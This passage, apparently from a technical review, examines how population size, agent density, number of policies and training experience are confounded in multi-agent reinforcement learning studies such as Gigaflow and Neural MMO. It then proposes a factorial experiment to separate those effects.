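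This is strong evidence that robust cooperation is possible without a population, but weaker evidence that a population adds nothing. Jha and colleagues compared training on many kitchens with one partner to training on one kitchen with many partners. They did not train a population on many kitchens, so it is unclear whether the benefits of the two kinds of variety would add up.

### One policy for all the traffic

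The largest single-policy experiment is in driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, an Apple simulator in which one network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 per world. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in training, without any human driving data.

Gigaflow's drivers share one policy network but behave differently. Each gets its own randomly chosen reward weights, which set how heavily it is penalised for collisions, running red lights or leaving its lane, and the network receives these weights as an input. Some drivers are cautious, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Each driver therefore meets many kinds of opponent, and because it cannot see their weights, it has to be ready for all of them.

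The policy beat the previous best systems on three driving benchmarks, even though each of those systems was specialised for its benchmark. The other vehicles in these tests followed rules or recorded human routes, so the policy had not trained with them. In one benchmark it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five of them. They do not report a version with several networks, so it is unclear whether more policies would have improved it further.

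Later attempts have had mixed results. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained similar policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The policies scored about 30 out of 100 on one of the same benchmarks, where Gigaflow scored 93. Their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had at most 630 years of simulated driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500.

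Most of their failures had little to do with other drivers. The policies broke rules at traffic lights and stop signs, sometimes by using the oncoming lane to get round a red light. One of their two policies hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow's did. But the cars got stuck in 17% of scenarios, sometimes because they met an oncoming car while overtaking and neither gave way. Copies of one policy can learn a shared way out of such a standoff, but a car that follows fixed rules will not have learned it.

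Training a driving policy among copies of itself does not always help. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy trained to drive a single car among recorded and rule-following traffic with a version that also drove up to ten of the surrounding cars. The self-play version showed no consistent advantage across six evaluations, even though it had twice as many training updates.

The main risk of relying on one policy is that its copies develop conventions that others don't share. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that pure self-play can produce driving habits that work well among copies but are alien to people. They address this by adding a small amount of human driving data to self-play training.

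## Training experience and other quantities that change with population size

The two DriveZero policies differed in how many training updates they received as well as in the traffic they drove among. Studies of population size nearly always have this problem, because adding agents or policies also changes how much each policy practises, how noisy its updates are and how much room each agent has.

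### Why something always changes

An observation here means the record of one agent's tick: what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. A policy learns only from the agents that run on it, so three equations tie the quantities together:

total observations = copies of the world × concurrent agents × ticks

observations per policy = total observations ÷ distinct policies

density = concurrent agents ÷ map area

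Raising the number of concurrent agents from 16 to 128 increases total experience eightfold unless the experimenter cuts the number of ticks or environment copies to an eighth. It also increases agent density unless the map grows.

Suppose an experimenter compares three set-ups, each in a single world that stays full, and equalises a different quantity each time:

| Equalised quantity | Set-up | Ticks | Observations per policy | Total observations |
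|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticks | 16 agents, 1 policy | 1 million | 16 million | 16 million |
| Ticks | 128 agents, 1 policy | 1 million | 128 million | 128 million |
| Ticks | 128 agents, 8 policies | 1 million | 16 million | 128 million |
| Observations per policy | 16 agents, 1 policy | 1 million | 16 million | 16 million |
| Observations per policy | 128 agents, 1 policy | 125,000 | 16 million | 16 million |
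| Observations per policy | 128 agents, 8 policies | 1 million | 16 million | 128 million |
| Total observations | 16 agents, 1 policy | 1 million | 16 million | 16 million |
| Total observations | 128 agents, 1 policy | 125,000 | 16 million | 16 million |
| Total observations | 128 agents, 8 policies | 125,000 | 2 million | 16 million |

If every set-up trains for the same number of ticks, the policy shared by 128 agents gets eight times as much experience as any other policy in the comparison, and it could win a tournament for that reason alone. Giving every policy the same number of observations removes that advantage, but the set-up with eight policies then uses eight times as much experience in total as the others. If total experience is equal instead, each of the eight policies gets an eighth as much as the single policy in each other set-up, which puts the eight at a disadvantage.

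The quantity to hold constant across population sizes depends on the question. A designer who wants the best agent from a fixed computing budget should equalise total observations. A researcher testing whether agents learn more from competing with more rivals should equalise observations per policy, because otherwise each policy's training experience changes along with the number of rivals.

Even then, the 128 agents with one policy train for only 125,000 ticks. If episodes last 1,000 ticks, that is 125 episodes, compared with 1,000 for the 16 agents, so the 128 agents' policy trains on an eighth as many maps and groups of rivals. Their observations also overlap, because agents in one world share a map and a set of rivals.

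An experiment in *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows that differences in training experience can matter when population size changes. The agents had to reach targets on a 30 × 30 grid. They all used the same policy to move, and a separate step assigned agents to targets. One version was trained with 5 agents and another with 20. Both received 2 billion observations in total, so the version with 5 agents played four times as many episodes.

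Training with fewer agents worked better at every group size tested. A single agent reached its target 74.5% of the time after training in groups of five and 59.6% after training in groups of 20. When 50 agents were tested together, the success rates were 98.4% and 96.9%. The gap was attributed to the trips each policy had practised. With 20 agents to choose from, the assignment step could usually find short trips, so the policy rarely practised some of the long ones. Competition did not contribute to the gap, because the agents did not get in one another's way.

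### What equal training meant in Neural MMO

The 2019 tournament trained every policy for the same number of lifetimes, which *Neural MMO* describes as the fairest available measure of training progress. For a designer with a fixed budget, this rule favours the larger groups, because they used more lifetimes in total. The tournament did not test how the larger groups would have performed with the same total as the smaller ones.

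Lifetimes are also an uneven measure of training experience, because a life of 150 ticks yields three times as many observations as a life of 50. Agents in uncrowded worlds had more food each and may have lived longer. If so, the smallest group had the most observations per policy, and the larger groups won despite having fewer.

The researchers also kept the batch (the data behind each round of updates) the same size in every experiment and split it among the policies. With eight policies, each policy's update used about an eighth of the data. If the observations were independent, that would make the estimated direction of improvement about 2.8 times (the square root of eight) as noisy. The researchers regard this as a handicap for the larger groups. They had found that larger batches always made training more stable.

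Splitting the batch also changes the number of updates. If each update uses an eighth of the data and each policy gets the same amount of data overall, a policy in the largest group receives eight times as many updates as it would with the full batch. Training used Adam, an update method whose step size depends little on the scale of the gradient estimates, so a smaller batch does not necessarily mean a smaller step. More updates from the same data can speed up learning or make it erratic, so the split could have helped or hurt the larger groups.

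In 2021, Suarez and colleagues equalised time instead, giving each population cap one day of training. A world with more agents takes longer to simulate each tick, so it completes fewer ticks in a day. But some of the work in each tick, such as updating the map, does not depend on the number of agents. Suppose this fixed work takes as long as simulating 32 agents. Each tick would then take eight times as long with 256 agents as with 4, but would produce 64 times as many observations. Over the day, the larger world would complete an eighth as many ticks and collect eight times as many observations, all used to train the same shared policy.

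Batch size probably differed too. If Suarez and colleagues used their small-map setting of 8,192 environment steps per batch in this experiment, a batch held at most about 33,000 observations with a population cap of 4 and about 2.1 million with a cap of 256. Small, noisy batches could explain the unstable learning at the cap of 4 even if competitive pressure had no effect.

Most of these effects favour the largest cap, although it probably had fewer updates. Some of the increase in average lifetime at larger caps may therefore come from more practice and steadier training. Running 64 copies of the 4-agent world for every copy of the 256-agent world would have given both the same number of observations per tick.

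### How recent studies control experience

Several recent studies of large groups controlled some of these quantities more carefully. None used a competitive survival game, so they are more useful as examples of method than as evidence about competitive pressure.

*A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a larger grid for larger groups. It also raises the time limit, from 28 steps for 4 agents to 160 for 128, because trips are longer on a larger grid. It allows about 2 billion observations in total at every group size. That is 500 million per agent in a group of 4 and about 16 million in a group of 128, but a policy shared by all the agents gets the full 2 billion in both cases.

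The first column of the grid, where all agents started, became more crowded as the population grew, even though the grid's area was scaled with the number of agents. The side of a square grows only with the square root of its area, so the column had 14 cells for 4 agents and 80 cells for 128, and crowding there rose from about 0.3 agents per cell to 1.6. This did no harm in a task where agents could not block one another, but Neural MMO agents enter at the edge of the map and compete for food there.

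The size of the learning problem can also change. The researchers compared their method with MAPPO, a standard algorithm for cooperative agents. MAPPO's policy had to track every target, so its input for N agents was 5 + 3N numbers, which is 17 for 4 agents and 389 for 128. With 8 agents, MAPPO got fewer than 70% of them to their targets within the budget. The researchers' method used one agent's position and target as input, and it got more than 99% of agents to their targets with 128 agents. A larger group can thus do badly because its network has a harder input to process, regardless of its rivals or partners.

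Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) kept the average experience per agent equal across population sizes in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*. In each interaction, a speaker chose a symbol to pick out one object in a scene, and a listener had to guess the object. Every agent had its own network. The researchers trained populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 until agents had averaged 100,000 interactions each, which took 500,000, 5 million and 50 million interactions in total. If the population of 1,000 had also stopped at 500,000 interactions, its agents would have averaged only 1,000 each.

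Success fell slightly as the population grew, from 99.0% to 97.4% and then 95.9%, while agents agreed on symbols about equally well at all three sizes. Each agent had about the same amount of practice at every size, but agents in larger populations had less practice with each partner. Each of the 45 possible pairs in a population of 10 met about 11,000 times, compared with about 100 times for each of the 499,500 pairs in a population of 1,000. The researchers suggest that knowledge takes longer to spread when agents have more partners.

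A second experiment by Toquebiau and colleagues is relevant to the batches in the 2019 tournament. They trained populations of 100 agents on 10 million interactions, with updates after every 1, 10, 100 or 500 interactions, and tuned the learning rate (the step size of updates) separately for each batch size. Larger batches led to less success and less agreement on symbols, possibly in part because agents kept the same partner for a whole batch. However, when agents kept their partners but updated after every interaction, they did better than with batches of 10 or 100. More frequent updates evidently helped here, whereas larger batches gave steadier training in Neural MMO. An experimenter therefore cannot know in advance whether larger batches will improve or worsen the result.

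Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SrSv*, fixed the number of training epochs, or rounds of training. They trained simulated cars to reach targets without colliding, using 8, 16 or 32 cars at a time, and then tested the policies in groups of up to 1,024. These are the shares of cars that reached their targets with the researchers' own method:

| Cars in the test | 8 training cars, 100 epochs | 16 training cars, 100 epochs | 32 training cars, 100 epochs | 8 training cars, 300 epochs |
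|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82% | 76% | 80% | 93% |
| 64 | 63% | 48% | 80% | 91% |
| 256 | 66% | 50% | 62% | 92% |
| 512 | 34% | 30% | 24% | 81% |

In Wan and colleagues' tests, results did not steadily improve or worsen as more cars trained together. Training with 16 cars gave worse results than training with 8 in all four tests, and worse results than training with 32 in three of them. Wan and colleagues conclude that policies scale less well when more cars train together, which is true of the test with 512 cars, but in the test with 64 the policy trained with 32 did best.

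Tripling the number of epochs made far more difference than changing the number of training cars. With 512 cars, it raised the result for 8 training cars from 34% to 81%, while the three training sizes differed by only 10 percentage points. The cars shared weights, so if an epoch covers the same number of simulated steps for every group, 32 cars also supplied four times as many observations as 8. Whether or not it does, all three groups still had much to learn at 100 epochs, and a group that learns more slowly at first might later catch up with or overtake the others.

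Another approach is to keep raising the number of agents until the gains stop. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (Li, Wang and Jin, 2026) reports such a plateau at 50 to 100 agents, but these were a sample used to represent a population of 10,000, not competitors in a small world. The method learns from recorded play and assumes that others affect an agent only through the average state of the whole population. The plateau therefore shows how many agents are needed to represent a population, which may differ from the number of rivals an agent needs in training to become skilful.

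The method's assumption that only the average matters fits some games better than others. Where it holds, an agent with 100 neighbours has nearly the same experience as one with 10,000. In Neural MMO, by contrast, a single neighbour with a melee attack can kill an agent, whatever the rest of the population does. One of the study's three test games is a battle between two teams, but it mainly rewards attacks and kills rather than survival.

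Li and colleagues also found that their method produced better plans as the population grew from 100 to 10,000, with little gain beyond 5,000. They attribute this to the average becoming a better approximation in larger populations. But each dataset held 1,000 episodes regardless of population size, so the datasets for 10,000 agents contained 100 times as many individual histories as those for 100. The extra data could account for some of the improvement.

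### What changed in each study

The same accounting applies to the main experiments on population size. The table compares the largest setting in each with the smallest, and gives density at the cap where the experimenters set one:

| Experiment | Density | Map area | Distinct policies | Experience per policy | Total experience | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 Neural MMO tournament, caps of 16 to 128 | 8 times higher | Same | 1 to 8 | Same number of lifetimes | 8 times more lifetimes | Merged worlds at several caps |
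| 2021 Neural MMO, caps of 4 to 256 | 64 times higher | Same | 1 | One day of training | One day of training | Among own copies |
| 2021 Neural MMO, small and large maps | 16 times lower | 64 times larger | 1 | Not equalised | Not equalised | Among own copies, on both map sizes |
| McKee and colleagues' four games | Same | Same | 1 to 8, or 16 in one game | Same | 8 or 16 times more | Mixed groups on a familiar level |
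| Czempin and Gleave's Laser Tag | Same | Same | 1 to 81 | Same | 81 times more | New attackers |
| Rudolph and colleagues' five games | Same | Same | 1, or a growing number | Lower with more policies | Same | Exact exploitability |
| Bejjani and colleagues' beach worlds | Same at the start | 256 times larger | 128 to 32,768 at the start | One lifetime per network | Roughly in proportion to area | Each population in its own world |

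The experiments that varied only the number of policies are the easiest to interpret, because the only other quantity that changed was experience, either in total or per policy. Those that varied the number of concurrent agents are harder to interpret, because each also changed density, map area or the number of policies.

### An experiment that would separate them

A factorial experiment tests every combination of the values chosen for several quantities. The three that matter most here are the number of concurrent agents (16 or 128), the number of tiles per agent (400 or 50) and the number of distinct policies (1 or 8), which give eight conditions. Two of these correspond to the smallest and largest settings in the 2019 tournament, because an 80 × 80 map has 400 tiles per agent at a cap of 16 and 50 at a cap of 128. Those two conditions differ in all three quantities, and testing the other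 six would show which differences mattered.

Running extra copies of the smaller worlds keeps experience per policy equal:

| Concurrent agents | Tiles per agent | Map side (tiles) | Distinct policies | Copies of the world | Observations per policy per tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 400 | 80 | 1 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 16 | 400 | 80 | 8 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| 16 | 50 | 28 | 1 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 16 | 50 | 28 | 8 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
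| 128 | 400 | 226 | 1 | 32 | 4,096 |
| 128 | 400 | 226 | 8 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 128 | 50 | 80 | 1 | 32 | 4,096 |
| 128 | 50 | 80 | 8 | 256 | 4,096 |

Every policy then has the same batch size and the same number of ticks, observations and updates. Total experience and the number of copies still differ, and eight policies together use eight times as much experience as one. Using at least 32 copies should limit the effect of the second difference, since Suarez and colleagues found that agents trained on 32 maps did about as well on new maps as on familiar ones.

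The experimenter would have to change some of Neural MMO's rules. If agents enter only at the edge, the edges of large maps are crowded even when there are plenty of tiles per agent, so agents should enter at random points across the map. Small maps are also mostly border, and an agent that sees 15 × 15 tiles would see more than a quarter of a 28 × 28 map. It would therefore help to join opposite edges, so that an agent that walks off one side reappears on the other.

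The world should also replace each dead agent immediately, because a cap alone does not keep the number of agents fixed when many starve.

To test the policies, the experimenter would place a few agents of each among the same held-out opponents, in all four combinations of crowd size and density. The score for an eight-policy condition should be the average of its policies, because using the best one would give that condition eight chances at a lucky policy, compared with one for a single-policy condition. The experimenter would also test each policy alone in an empty world, as Leibo and colleagues did with their clams, to see whether it had learned to forage better or only to cope with rivals.

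Ten random seeds per condition would make 80 training runs. A factorial design uses all of them for each main comparison, so 40 runs with 16 agents would be compared with 40 runs with 128, and the same 80 runs would also be split evenly by density and by number of policies. The design can also show whether one quantity matters only in combination with another, for example if crowding helps only when agents have different policies.

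If skill depends on density but not on the number of agents, scarcity is probably what makes agents more skilful, and shrinking the map would work as well as adding agents. If skill depends on the number of agents at a fixed density, the benefit comes from something else about large worlds, such as longer distances or a larger pool of survivors. If skill depends only on the number of policies, large populations help only by providing varied opponents.

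Two small additions would address the remaining accounting problems. Saving every policy at regular intervals would allow comparisons at equal total experience without further training. For example, the experimenter could compare the eight-policy conditions after an eighth of their training with the one-policy conditions at the end. Retraining one condition with batches an eighth of the size, and so eight times as many updates, would directly measure the effect of the 2019 batch rule.

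The eight-policy conditions would use most of the compute. If each policy trains on 1 billion observations, the four one-policy conditions need 4 billion and the four eight-policy conditions need 32 billion. Ten seeds would bring the experiment to 360 billion. In 2021, one graphics card with 32 processor cores could train on 1 billion observations in a few days. At three days per billion, the whole experiment would take about three years on one such machine, or two weeks on 80. The one-policy conditions alone would need a ninth of that compute and would be enough to separate the effect of density from that of the number of concurrent agents.
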